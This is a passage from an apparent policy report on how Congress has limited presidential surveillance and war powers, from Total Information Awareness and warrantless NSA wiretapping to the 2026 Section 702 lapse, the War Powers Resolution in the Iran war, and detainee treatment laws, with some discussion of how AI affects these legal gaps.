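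Related projects worked on translating foreign speech and recognizing people at a distance by their faces or the way they walked. The Pentagon said it was only doing research and tested the system with invented data and intelligence that agencies already held legally. It also planned software to hide names until an analyst had authority to see them. The goal was reasonable, since agencies had failed to combine what they knew before the September 11 attacks. But to find a few plotters, the finished system would have had to search the records of millions of people under no suspicion.

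After newspapers drew attention to the program in November 2002, Congress restricted it through an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, which became law in February 2003 as part of a spending act. The amendment cut off research money unless the administration sent Congress a detailed report within 90 days or the president certified that stopping the work would endanger national security. It also barred every agency from deploying the system unless a law specifically authorized it. This ban did not apply to lawful military operations abroad, or to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not "United States persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents).

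The Pentagon delivered the report in May and changed "Total" in the program's name to "Terrorism". In July, senators revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations. He resigned soon afterward.

The defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004, passed in September 2003, went further and barred spending on the program, its components and "any successor program". But it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only abroad or against foreigners, a restriction similar to the one in the February law.

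In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's most important parts had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters. The prototype of the whole system had been renamed "Basketball", and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks had been renamed "Topsail". The same contractors continued some of the work. It is not publicly known whether agencies later used the tools on Americans' records.

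Congress closed Poindexter's office, and no agency openly built the system he had described. However, the details of one exception were secret, so the public could not check how broadly officials read it. The ban on successor programs was also probably short-lived, because it covered money in "this or any other Act", wording that the Government Accountability Office usually reads as lasting one fiscal year unless the law adds a term like "hereafter". A 2007 law requires agencies to report data mining to Congress each year if it searches for suspicious patterns, but not if it starts from a named person.

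In 2002, the Pentagon needed a visible research program, Total Information Awareness, to try to link and search personal records, and Congress was able to cut off its funding by law in 2003. A general-purpose model can already translate, link records and answer questions about them, so a modern version of that law would have to name the forbidden use, as would a limit on AI targeting.

### The warrantless program, 2001 to 2007

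While Congress debated Total Information Awareness, the NSA was already running a secret program that bypassed FISA. President George W. Bush authorized it in October 2001 and renewed it about every 45 days. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails without court orders if it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected phone and internet records in bulk, including those of Americans.

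The Justice Department published its main legal defense in January 2006. It relied first on the resolution that Congress passed after September 11, which authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The department argued that intercepting an enemy's communications is a normal part of war, so Congress had approved the program and Bush was in Jackson's first category. It pointed out that the Supreme Court had read the same resolution in 2004 to permit detaining enemy fighters, although the text does not mention detention. If that argument failed, the department claimed preclusive power, arguing that FISA would be unconstitutional as applied to the program because Congress may not restrict how the commander in chief gathers intelligence on an enemy during a war.

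The first argument was weak. FISA already had a rule for wartime, the fifteen-day exception, and Congress would be unlikely to repeal it through a general resolution on force. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales also said the administration had considered asking Congress to amend FISA, but members had advised that this would be difficult if not impossible. It is hard to argue that Congress had already approved something it would probably have refused. The second argument is harder to dismiss because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it, but accepting it would leave Congress with no way to control domestic surveillance in a war without a clear end.

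The first serious resistance came from inside the executive branch in March 2004, when Justice Department lawyers refused to certify part of the program as legal. Bush renewed it without their certification, then changed it when senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interceptions on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. A judge in Detroit ruled the program illegal in 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications.

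The administration moved the interceptions under FISA court orders in January 2007, and Congress passed a temporary law that August. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 gave the executive much of what it wanted. Its Section 702 allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, and the act also gave phone companies that had helped the NSA immunity from lawsuits. In return, Congress required individual court orders to target Americans abroad. It also rewrote the exclusivity rule so that only an *express* statutory authorization could create another exception, to counter Bush's argument from the 2001 resolution.

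The program ran for more than five years despite FISA, and nobody went to prison for violating the law. But FISA gave the Justice Department's lawyers a legal reason to object, and after the program became public, the administration eventually went back to Congress instead of relying on preclusive power.

### Section 702 after the June 2026 deadline

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit general rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it. If the FISA court approves the rules, the government can order American communications companies to assist for up to a year. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Targets must be foreigners abroad, but the government also collects their communications with Americans, and the FBI and other agencies can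 search for those communications without a warrant.

The FBI counted 7,413 searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Goitein (2026), a critic of the program, told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI has not tracked all its searches. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that no warrant is necessary because the government already lawfully holds the data, just as the FBI needs no warrant to get a suspect's tax returns from the IRS. But in February 2025, a federal court became the first to require a warrant for such searches. The case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

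Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and on June 12, 2026, the law expired without a renewal. In April the House had passed a three-year renewal 235–191 without a warrant requirement (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026), but it attached a ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, a provision the Senate's leader had already ruled out. Congress passed a 45-day extension instead (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), Democratic support fell after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, as temporary head of national intelligence. A last attempt at a short extension failed in the House.

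Surveillance continued anyway because the 2008 law keeps existing court approvals in effect until they expire. The FISA court had reportedly approved another year in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. After that date, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target whose communications it collects under FISA.

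The expiry could revive the dispute over exclusivity. Days before the deadline, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. A president can authorize much spying abroad that FISA does not regulate. But an order letting the NSA intercept Americans' international calls inside the United States without court approval would conflict with the exclusivity rule, which did not expire. The president would then probably have to repeat Bush's claim of preclusive power.

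By early December, Congress had not restored Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach it to the 2027 defense bill before the new Congress takes office in January (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, also wants it passed by then, because he expects the next Congress to approve only "a very different 702". Supporters stress its military value. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said losing it would "increase risk to the Joint Force" (quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*). The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

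AI complicates the proposed warrant rule. The 2008 law, as later amended, defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications, which suggests an analyst typing in a name or phone number. An agency could instead have a model read everything it has collected on a foreign target and summarize the target's contacts, including Americans. No one would have entered an American's name, so lawyers could argue about whether a query had taken place.

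### Data the government can buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government generally needs a warrant to demand seven days or more of a person's location records from phone companies. The FBI had obtained months of a robbery suspect's records without one. Chief Justice Roberts called such records "a detailed chronicle of a person's physical presence". In June 2026 the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, as Just Security explains.

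The government argues that *Carpenter* applies only when an agency compels a company to hand over records. On this view, if a weather app sells its users' locations to a broker, an agency can buy them like any other customer. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the opinion did not consider "collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security", which gives the Pentagon a further argument. The Supreme Court has not decided whether buying data can be a search.

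The Pentagon admits it buys commercial data but has not said how much. Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to a 2020 report by the news site Motherboard. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden it bought phone location data that included devices in the United States. The agency kept the American data separate and said its staff had received permission to search it five times in two and a half years. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database that grows by more than 100 billion internet traffic records a day.

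Most of the Pentagon's rules for this data were written by the Pentagon itself or the president. Executive Order 12333, which Reagan issued in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect information on Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. The Pentagon's 2016 manual allows its intelligence units to collect "publicly available" information for an authorized mission, and its definition of that term includes anything "available to the public by subscription or purchase". A separate directive dates from 1971, after the Army's files on protesters became public. It generally bars the rest of the department from collecting information on civilians who have no connection to the department, with exceptions for needs such as protecting bases.

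A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data. Just Security criticizes the framework for letting each agency decide whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of Americans' information, and for not listing location tracking as sensitive. The first official report on the agencies' data purchases appeared in September 2026. Sherman (2026) writes in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report gave new figures on sensitive data and spending but covered only the intelligence agencies.

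These rules can be applied to the earlier example of a Pentagon security office that buys a year of phone location data for a whole city to learn who has been watching a naval base.

| Law or rule | Why it probably allows the search |
|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | The government did not compel anyone to hand over the records |
| FISA | Buying stored records is not "electronic surveillance" under the act |
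| Stored Communications Act (1986) | It restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but generally not what a data broker may sell |
| Posse Comitatus Act | The office is protecting a base, not enforcing civilian law |
| Pentagon directive of 1971 | It has an exception for protecting bases |

### How AI widens the gap

Agencies combined purchased data long before they had language models. Older software mostly matched records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number, and analysts often had to sort the information into categories first. A language model can work directly on messy text and connect records that share no identifier. In studies cited by Just Security, models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

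An analyst can also start with an opinion instead of a suspect, for example by asking a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration raids. Models can infer political views from text that does not state them, but they also make mistakes. One study found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. The Brennan Center warns that military systems may mistake satire for a real threat. An analyst who fears blame for ignoring a warning may pass it on without checking it, and the person it names could end up on a watchlist.

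The old limits on surveillance depended partly on how much labor it took. The Army needed 1,500 agents to keep files on 100,000 people, and monitoring most Americans was never worth an agent's time. Congress had little reason to forbid what no agency had the staff to do. Some AI companies' contracts now restrict this kind of analysis, but only for their own models.

### Bills to close the gap

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending, and its 2026 version would also renew Section 702 with new limits (EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*). On November 12, more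 than 25 civil society groups urged Congress to close the data broker gap and not to add Section 702 to the defense bill at the last minute.

Defenders of the purchases argue that it makes little sense to stop the Pentagon from buying what advertisers and foreign governments can buy. The data can also help find spies or show the military what an enemy could learn about U.S. troops. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can put someone on a watchlist or open an investigation. Congress could let agencies use the data with a court order. In 2004, a Pentagon-appointed committee reviewing Total Information Awareness recommended a similar approach. It called the program "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and wanted the FISA court to approve data mining that involved identifiable information about Americans.

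The timing favors supporters of a purchase ban more than it did in 2024. Section 702's remaining authority runs out in March, and the intelligence agencies want it renewed, so members can demand limits on purchased data in exchange. They will lose much of that leverage if the defense bill renews Section 702 in December without conditions.

A ban on purchases would leave the government free to analyze records it already holds, such as visa files, travel records and data it bought earlier. Congress would have to regulate the analysis to cover those records, as a proposed ban on AI monitoring in the 2027 defense bill would try to do.

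## War powers from Vietnam to Iran

During the Vietnam War, Congress tried to limit the president's power to send forces into combat. It first cut off money for parts of the war, and President Nixon obeyed the cutoffs, although they came late. In November 1973, five years before it passed FISA, Congress passed a general law, the War Powers Resolution, which presidents have found easier to avoid. They have argued, for example, that an operation with little risk to American forces does not count as "hostilities", which could exempt much of the fighting that uncrewed weapons do.

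### The Vietnam funding bans

In April 1970 Nixon sent troops into Cambodia to attack North Vietnamese bases. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church proposed cutting off money for American troops there. After months of opposition, they attached the ban to a foreign aid bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress is loath to pull purse strings*. The ban became law in January 1971, about six months after the troops had left. It covered only ground troops and advisers, so the Air Force could keep bombing Cambodia, and did for another two and a half years.

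Later in 1971 Congress approved a measure by Senator Mike Mansfield that called on Nixon to set a date for leaving Vietnam. When Nixon signed the bill, he said he did not consider the measure binding. The measure declared a policy but withheld no money, and Nixon ignored it.

The last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973 under a peace agreement, but the bombing of Cambodia continued. In June Congress passed a spending bill that would have cut off money for the bombing immediately. Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. But the fiscal year ended on June 30, and the government needed a new spending law to keep operating, so Nixon accepted a compromise that let the bombing continue until August 15.

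After that date, the government could not spend money on American combat in, over or off the shores of Cambodia, Laos, North Vietnam or South Vietnam, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ban also covered money that Congress had already appropriated, so the Pentagon could not keep fighting with leftover funds. The bombing ended on August 15 (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations*, 2007).

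The 1973 bombing ban worked mainly because Congress attached it to a spending law. Nixon could veto a standalone ban, but he could not run the government for long without funding. It was also easy to see whether the bombing had stopped, which made the ban hard to evade.

Congress was slow to cut off funding for the Vietnam War because members did not want to do so while American troops were under fire. When South Vietnam fell in 1975, critics still accused Congress of having undermined the war effort. Uncrewed weapons might make such votes easier, since cutting off money for drones would not leave soldiers without ammunition.

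### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto on November 7, 1973. The law declares that a president may send forces into hostilities without authorization from Congress only in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. The executive branch has never accepted that limit. It claims that presidents may act alone if an operation serves important national interests and is too limited in "nature, scope and duration" to amount to a war, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Presidential War Powers* (2020).

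The rest of the law is a procedure:

1. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities.
2. He must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where circumstances clearly indicate "imminent involvement" in them.
3. He must stop using the forces within 60 days of the date when he submitted the report or should have, whichever is earlier, unless Congress authorizes the operation.
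4. He may take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the safety of the troops requires it while he withdraws them.
5. Congress may order the forces out at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign.

The 60-day clock was meant to work without a vote, so that a president who wanted to keep fighting would need a majority in Congress. Presidents have looked for ways to avoid starting it. The law also requires reports on some deployments that don't involve hostilities, and those reports don't start the clock. The lawyer Scott Anderson explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026) that a president can therefore say he is reporting "consistent with" the law and leave unclear which kind of report he means.

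In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes. The ruling weakened the removal procedure, because the procedure relies on a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president. No court has ruled on the procedure itself, and a few scholars defend it, arguing that Congress is using its own war powers. But most lawyers think it is unconstitutional, according to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026).

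Congress responded in 1983 by giving the Senate a fast procedure for *joint* resolutions, which have the force of law once the president signs them. A simple majority can bring one to a vote without facing a filibuster. The House still has a fast procedure only for concurrent resolutions. Opponents of a war therefore tend to force votes on joint resolutions in the Senate and concurrent resolutions in the House.

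### Two vetoes

A joint resolution can bind the president, but he can veto it. In December 2018 the Senate voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, the first time it had passed such a measure under the 1983 procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). The House did not act before the session ended. In 2019 both chambers passed a new version, 54–46 in the Senate and 247–175 in the House. President Trump vetoed it, and the Senate voted 53–45 to override him, short of the two-thirds required.

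After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Congress passed a resolution against further hostilities with Iran, by 55–45 in the Senate and 227–186 in the House. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate's 49–44 vote to override fell short of the required two-thirds.

After *Chadha*, opponents of a war need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a president who is determined to continue. They have a better chance if they attach limits to a bill he wants. Anderson notes that the Yemen coalition later put limits on certain activities into annual defense legislation, which Trump accepted because he needed the rest of it.

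### What counts as "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya, and in May the resolution's 60-day limit expired without a vote to authorize the campaign. The Obama administration continued, arguing that the operation did not amount to hostilities. According to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, the administration cited the mission's limited scope and the low risks of escalation and of harm to American forces. By then other NATO countries were flying most of the strikes, while American forces mainly supplied fuel and intelligence and flew drones. Obama adopted this reading of the resolution even though senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department disagreed with it.

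The Trump administration used a similar argument in 2025. On September 2 the military struck a boat in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, killing 11 people. By the end of the 60 days, it had carried out at least 13 more attacks and killed more than 60 people, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. Lyngaas's *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes* reported that T. Elliot Gaiser, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers the strikes could go on without their approval.

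The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* quotes a senior official's explanation of the reasoning. The official argued that, even at its broadest, the law applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, and the people on the boats could not hit back. The Obama administration had listed several features of the Libya campaign, but this argument depended almost entirely on the safety of American personnel.

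The text of the War Powers Resolution gives the executive some support. It covers forces "introduced into" hostilities, which suggests people entering a fight, and Congress wrote it after about 58,000 Americans had died in the Vietnam War. Someone who thinks the law was meant to stop presidents from risking American lives without a vote could reasonably conclude that it does not cover an operation that risks none.

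Among the critics, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told Truthout that Congress deliberately chose "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict", to cover a clear danger of fighting as well as fighting itself. So broad a term would seem to include dozens of deliberate killings. POGO, a watchdog group, pointed out that the administration was also claiming to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, so the administration wanted the legal powers of a war without the time limit.

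The law's history also counts against the executive. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) notes that the bombing of Cambodia was one of the campaigns that led Congress to act in 1973. Bomber crews over Cambodia were in much less danger than soldiers on the ground in Vietnam, so a reading that depends mainly on risk to Americans could leave out one of the operations the law was written to prevent.

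### What the argument means for uncrewed weapons

If the executive's 2025 reading is right, the law will cover less of the fighting as machines do more of it. Suppose a Navy ship launches two hundred drones with the hunting mode described earlier. For four months they search part of another country and destroy every tank of a certain model they find, killing the crews and sometimes people nearby. The enemy has no weapon that can reach the ship, so under this reading the 60-day clock never starts. It might start if pilots flew the same missions, because the enemy could shoot them down.

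Remotely piloted drones already keep pilots out of danger. Autonomy would let a small crew run a much larger campaign and reduce the need to keep people or relay aircraft close enough to maintain a data link. A president could then do more damage before the risk to Americans became large enough to count.

The same fact weakens a second limit. To decide whether an operation is a "war" that needs Congress's approval under the Constitution, the executive branch looks for long and substantial fighting, typically with "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk", according to the test Anderson quotes. A campaign fought by machines could fall below both thresholds, even if it destroyed an army.

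The argument is weaker against an enemy with long-range missiles, which could fire at the ship or at an American base and bring back the risk. The reading therefore gives presidents the most freedom against opponents too weak to retaliate. A 2023 law requires a report after any attack that involves American forces, offensive or defensive, if older reporting rules do not already cover it, so Congress would probably also hear about the drone campaign, but that report does not start the 60-day clock.

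Congress could settle the question by defining "hostilities". Two bills from the Biden years, one in each chamber, would do so, shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days and automatically cut off money for unauthorized operations, according to Just Security. The definition matters most for drones, and it would need to depend on the force the United States uses, whether or not anyone can shoot back.

### The 2026 war with Iran

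On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran without authorization from Congress. Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ended on May 1. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7.

Presidents of both parties had used a version of this argument for separate strikes that they could present as unrelated. They treated each strike as a new set of hostilities with its own 60 days, a practice Finucane calls "salami slicing". The argument was harder to make in May because the Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13 and had disabled an Iranian ship on April 19 by firing on its engine. The law also covers situations where fighting is imminent, and Trump was threatening to resume the war.

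Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, argued that the clock had never stopped, according to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. In the same discussion, Finucane cited the Supreme Court's *Prize Cases*, which treated a blockade as an act of war. The administration could also have tried the Libya argument, but Anderson thought the campaign's size made it a poor fit. Trump called it "totally unconstitutional" to require him to seek approval after 60 days.

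Congress voted repeatedly on whether to stop the war. The first attempts failed in the Senate (JURIST, *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran*, 2026) and then in the House (Michigan Public, *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran*, 2026). In April the House came within one vote of passing a resolution to end hostilities (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *House narrowly rejects resolution directing Trump to end 'hostilities' in Iran*, 2026). The 60-day deadline changed few Republican senators' minds (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days*, 2026), but by June a handful of Republicans had switched sides.

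| Date (2026) | Chamber | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Senate | 47–53 | Rejected |
| March 5 | House | 212–219 | Rejected |
| April 16 | House | 213–214 | Rejected |
| April 30 | Senate | 47–50 | Rejected |
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Moved a joint resolution out of committee |
| June 3 | House | 215–208 | Passed a concurrent resolution |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Passed the House's concurrent resolution |
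| November 19 | Senate | 48–51 | Rejected a later resolution that the House had passed |

The June 23 vote was the first time both chambers had used the 1973 removal procedure to direct a president to withdraw forces (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). A White House official responded that the resolution had no force of law and had passed only because two Republicans were absent. The official also told ABC News that there were "no hostilities from which to remove U.S. forces" (*Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). The next day Trump berated Republican senators at the Capitol, and that night the Senate rejected a similar measure (Mascaro, 2026, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*).

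The resolution still has some legal weight. Presidents defend their power to use force alone partly by pointing to a long history in which Congress did not object, and here Congress did. Anderson and Just Security both argue that such a vote pushes the president toward Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest. That would matter in court, although it is unclear who could sue.

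It did not stop the war. On July 13 the White House notified Congress that it had resumed bombing, apparently on the theory that this was a new conflict with a new 60-day clock. The next day Senate Democrats blocked the 2027 defense bill from reaching the floor, where a 50–46 vote fell short of the 60 needed to proceed. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the bill "a referendum on the Iran war", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer said it could not become "a permission slip" for recklessness in Iran, according to ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026).

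A minority of senators was enough to block the bill, and the president could not veto their refusal. But a defense authorization bill does not supply money, so blocking it could not halt the bombing. The refusal also held up the bill's provisions on military AI, which were unrelated to Iran.

Senator Tim Kaine, who led the Senate's war powers votes, said in July that he would turn to appropriations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White House had asked for $87 billion in extra war-related funding, and Just Security urged Congress to attach a funding ban like the one that ended the bombing of Cambodia. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but they will not have enough votes on their own to overcome a filibuster or a veto. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects that they will need a bill Trump is unwilling to veto, as their predecessors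 did in 1973.

### Whether to fight and how to fight

The War Powers Resolution governs whether and for how long a president may use force, but it does not limit the weapons or software he uses. Claude was reportedly proposing targets in the first weeks of the Iran war, but the May 1 deadline would have been the same if officers had drawn up every target list by hand. With congressional authorization, the Pentagon could have used autonomous weapons from the first day without violating the resolution. Even if Trump had withdrawn all forces by the deadline, the law would not have restricted how the military used AI in the next conflict.

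Congress can use a funding ban to restrict which weapons the military uses. The 1971 ban on funding ground troops in Cambodia ruled out one means of fighting but allowed the air war to continue. Nixon obeyed it, though this was easy because the troops had already left. Congress could similarly refuse money for autonomous weapons in or over a particular country. The Pentagon would find such a ban harder to evade than a time limit that depends on the meaning of "hostilities", but inspectors would need access to the weapons' software and records to know whether the Pentagon had complied.

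## Laws on the treatment and transfer of detainees

Congress has also regulated how American forces conduct a war once it has begun, mostly through laws about prisoners. These laws led to the most open modern dispute over whether the president has preclusive powers, meaning powers that Congress cannot restrict at all. The oldest court ruling on that question arose from the capture of a merchant ship.

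### Captain Little's damages

Traders could easily evade the law that let the navy seize American ships sailing *to* French ports, so the secretary of the navy told his captains to catch ships sailing *from* those ports as well. In December 1799 Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, which turned out to be a Danish ship, on its way from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St. Thomas.

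Congress had authorized the navy to seize ships sailing in one direction only. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice Marshall took this to exclude seizures in the other direction, even though he thought the navy's reading of the law was "much better calculated to give it effect".

Marshall at first wanted to excuse an officer who had obeyed orders in good faith. His colleagues changed his mind, and he held that the orders could not "legalize an act" that would otherwise be "a plain trespass". Little owed $8,504 under the ruling, which Congress later covered.

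Congress had never expressly forbidden what Little did. The Court inferred the ban from a limited permission and applied it to a seizure made during hostilities. However, the Constitution specifically gives Congress power over "Captures on Land and Water", and the *Flying Fish* was a neutral trader, not an enemy warship, so someone who believes that Congress may not regulate combat can still accept the result.

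### The 2002 memo

The Bush administration made the opposite claim after the September 11 attacks. A federal statute makes it a crime to torture anyone outside the United States, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison, or death if the victim dies. In August 2002 Jay Bybee, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo on what the statute meant for interrogators. His deputy John Yoo was its main author. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Memoranda on Standards of Conduct of Interrogation*, reprint its constitutional argument, which went roughly as follows:

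1. Capturing and questioning the enemy is a core part of fighting a war.
2. The president has "complete discretion" over how to fight a war.
3. The torture statute should therefore not be read to cover interrogations he orders as commander in chief, and it would be unconstitutional if it did cover them.
4. The Justice Department could not prosecute officials who carried out those orders.

The argument depends on treating a prisoner in a cell like an enemy on the battlefield. In a second memo, written for the Pentagon in March 2003, Yoo argued that Congress could no more regulate interrogation than it could direct troop movements. The 2002 memo did not mention the steel seizure case. In other opinions, lawyers from the same office argued that Congress's power over captures covered ships and other property but not people.

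The memo leaked in June 2004, soon after the public learned that American soldiers had abused prisoners in Iraq, and the department withdrew it. Its replacement, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004), broadened the definition of torture. It also dropped the claim about presidential power without rejecting it, calling the discussion "unnecessary" because Bush had ordered that no one use torture.

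In October 2005 Steven Bradbury, the nominee to run the Office of Legal Counsel, told senators in written answers that he disagreed with the 2002 memo's claim about interrogation. The office formally rejected the claims as "not sustainable" in *Status of Certain OLC Opinions*, a memo dated January 15, 2009, five days before Bush left office. It found that Congress could set standards for detention and interrogation under its power to make rules for the armed forces, and it had "substantial doubts" that the captures power covered only property. But the office maintained that Congress may not "unduly constrain or inhibit" the president's decisions about military missions in the field, and that a generally valid law might be unconstitutional in particular circumstances. A president who wanted to resist a law on AI targeting would probably start from these two reservations, since they come from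 a memo that otherwise sided with Congress.

### The Detainee Treatment Act and the signing statement

In 2005, Senator John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured when he was a prisoner of war, proposed a law on interrogation, which the Senate adopted 90–9. Congress put identical provisions in that year's defense appropriations and authorization acts, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Bush could not block them without vetoing military funding.

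The Detainee Treatment Act's two main rules limited the Pentagon to the interrogation techniques listed in the Army Field Manual and banned "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment" of anyone in American custody anywhere. The first rule did not cover the CIA, which was running secret prisons abroad. According to the U.S. Code's *Detainee Treatment*, only a later law that specifically changes the second rule can override it. That wording makes it hard for a president to argue that a general authorization to use force has implicitly repealed the ban, as Bush's lawyers argued about the wiretapping law.

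Congress also gave interrogators a defense if the government had authorized a practice and a person of ordinary sense would not have known it was unlawful. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice counts in their favor, so a permissive memo from the executive's lawyers could still help protect interrogators who relied on it.

Bush signed the appropriations act on December 30, 2005. In his signing statement, *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense, Emergency Supplemental Appropriations* (2005), he wrote that the executive branch would interpret the detainee provisions "in a manner consistent with" his authority as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists took this to imply that he could disregard those provisions. Bush also said he would treat two other sections, which barred him from changing command relationships within the military, as "advisory".

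A signing statement has no legal effect, as Teaching American History explains, but it tells officials how the president wants them to read a law. It also lets him sign a bill he needs while objecting to part of it. Bush issued more than 160. The American Bar Association called such statements "contrary to the rule of law" when presidents use them to claim a right to ignore statutes. A defender could argue that a president who believes a clause is unconstitutional should say so publicly rather than disobey it in secret. But Bush's statement did little to make his position public, because it did not identify any technique he thought Congress could not forbid.

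### Hamdan v. Rumsfeld

Six months later, the Supreme Court ruled on whether the administration could try Salim Hamdan, a former driver for Osama bin Laden, before a military commission at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. The commission's rules allowed evidence obtained by coercion, and officials could exclude Hamdan from parts of his trial and never tell him what the evidence was.

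The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the commission was illegal. Congress's code of military justice required commissions to follow court-martial procedures where practicable and to comply with the law of war, and this commission did neither. In a footnote reprinted by Opinio Juris' *Case of the Month* (2006), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the president "may not disregard limitations" that Congress has properly placed on his powers. Justice Anthony Kennedy, concurring, put the case in Jackson's third category, where the president acts against the will of Congress.

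The footnote is the best modern authority for Congress, but it has limits. Stevens noted that the government did not argue otherwise, so the Court never had to reject a claim of preclusive power. The word "properly" also leaves open which restrictions Congress may impose. The trial was far removed from combat, since Hamdan had been in custody for about four years, and Kennedy saw no emergency that required special speed. The majority also quoted Chief Justice Chase's 1866 statement that Congress "cannot direct the conduct of campaigns".

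Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that Bush could ask Congress for the authority he wanted. Bush did, and in October 2006 Congress authorized a new system of commissions. This gave him much of the policy he wanted, although he had lost the claim that he could act alone.

### The 2015 interrogation law

In March 2008 President Bush vetoed a bill that would have made the CIA follow the Army Field Manual. President Obama imposed the same rule by executive order on his second full day in office, and told interrogators not to rely on the Justice Department's interrogation opinions from the Bush years. A later president could have revoked that order, so in November 2015 Congress wrote the rule into the defense authorization act.

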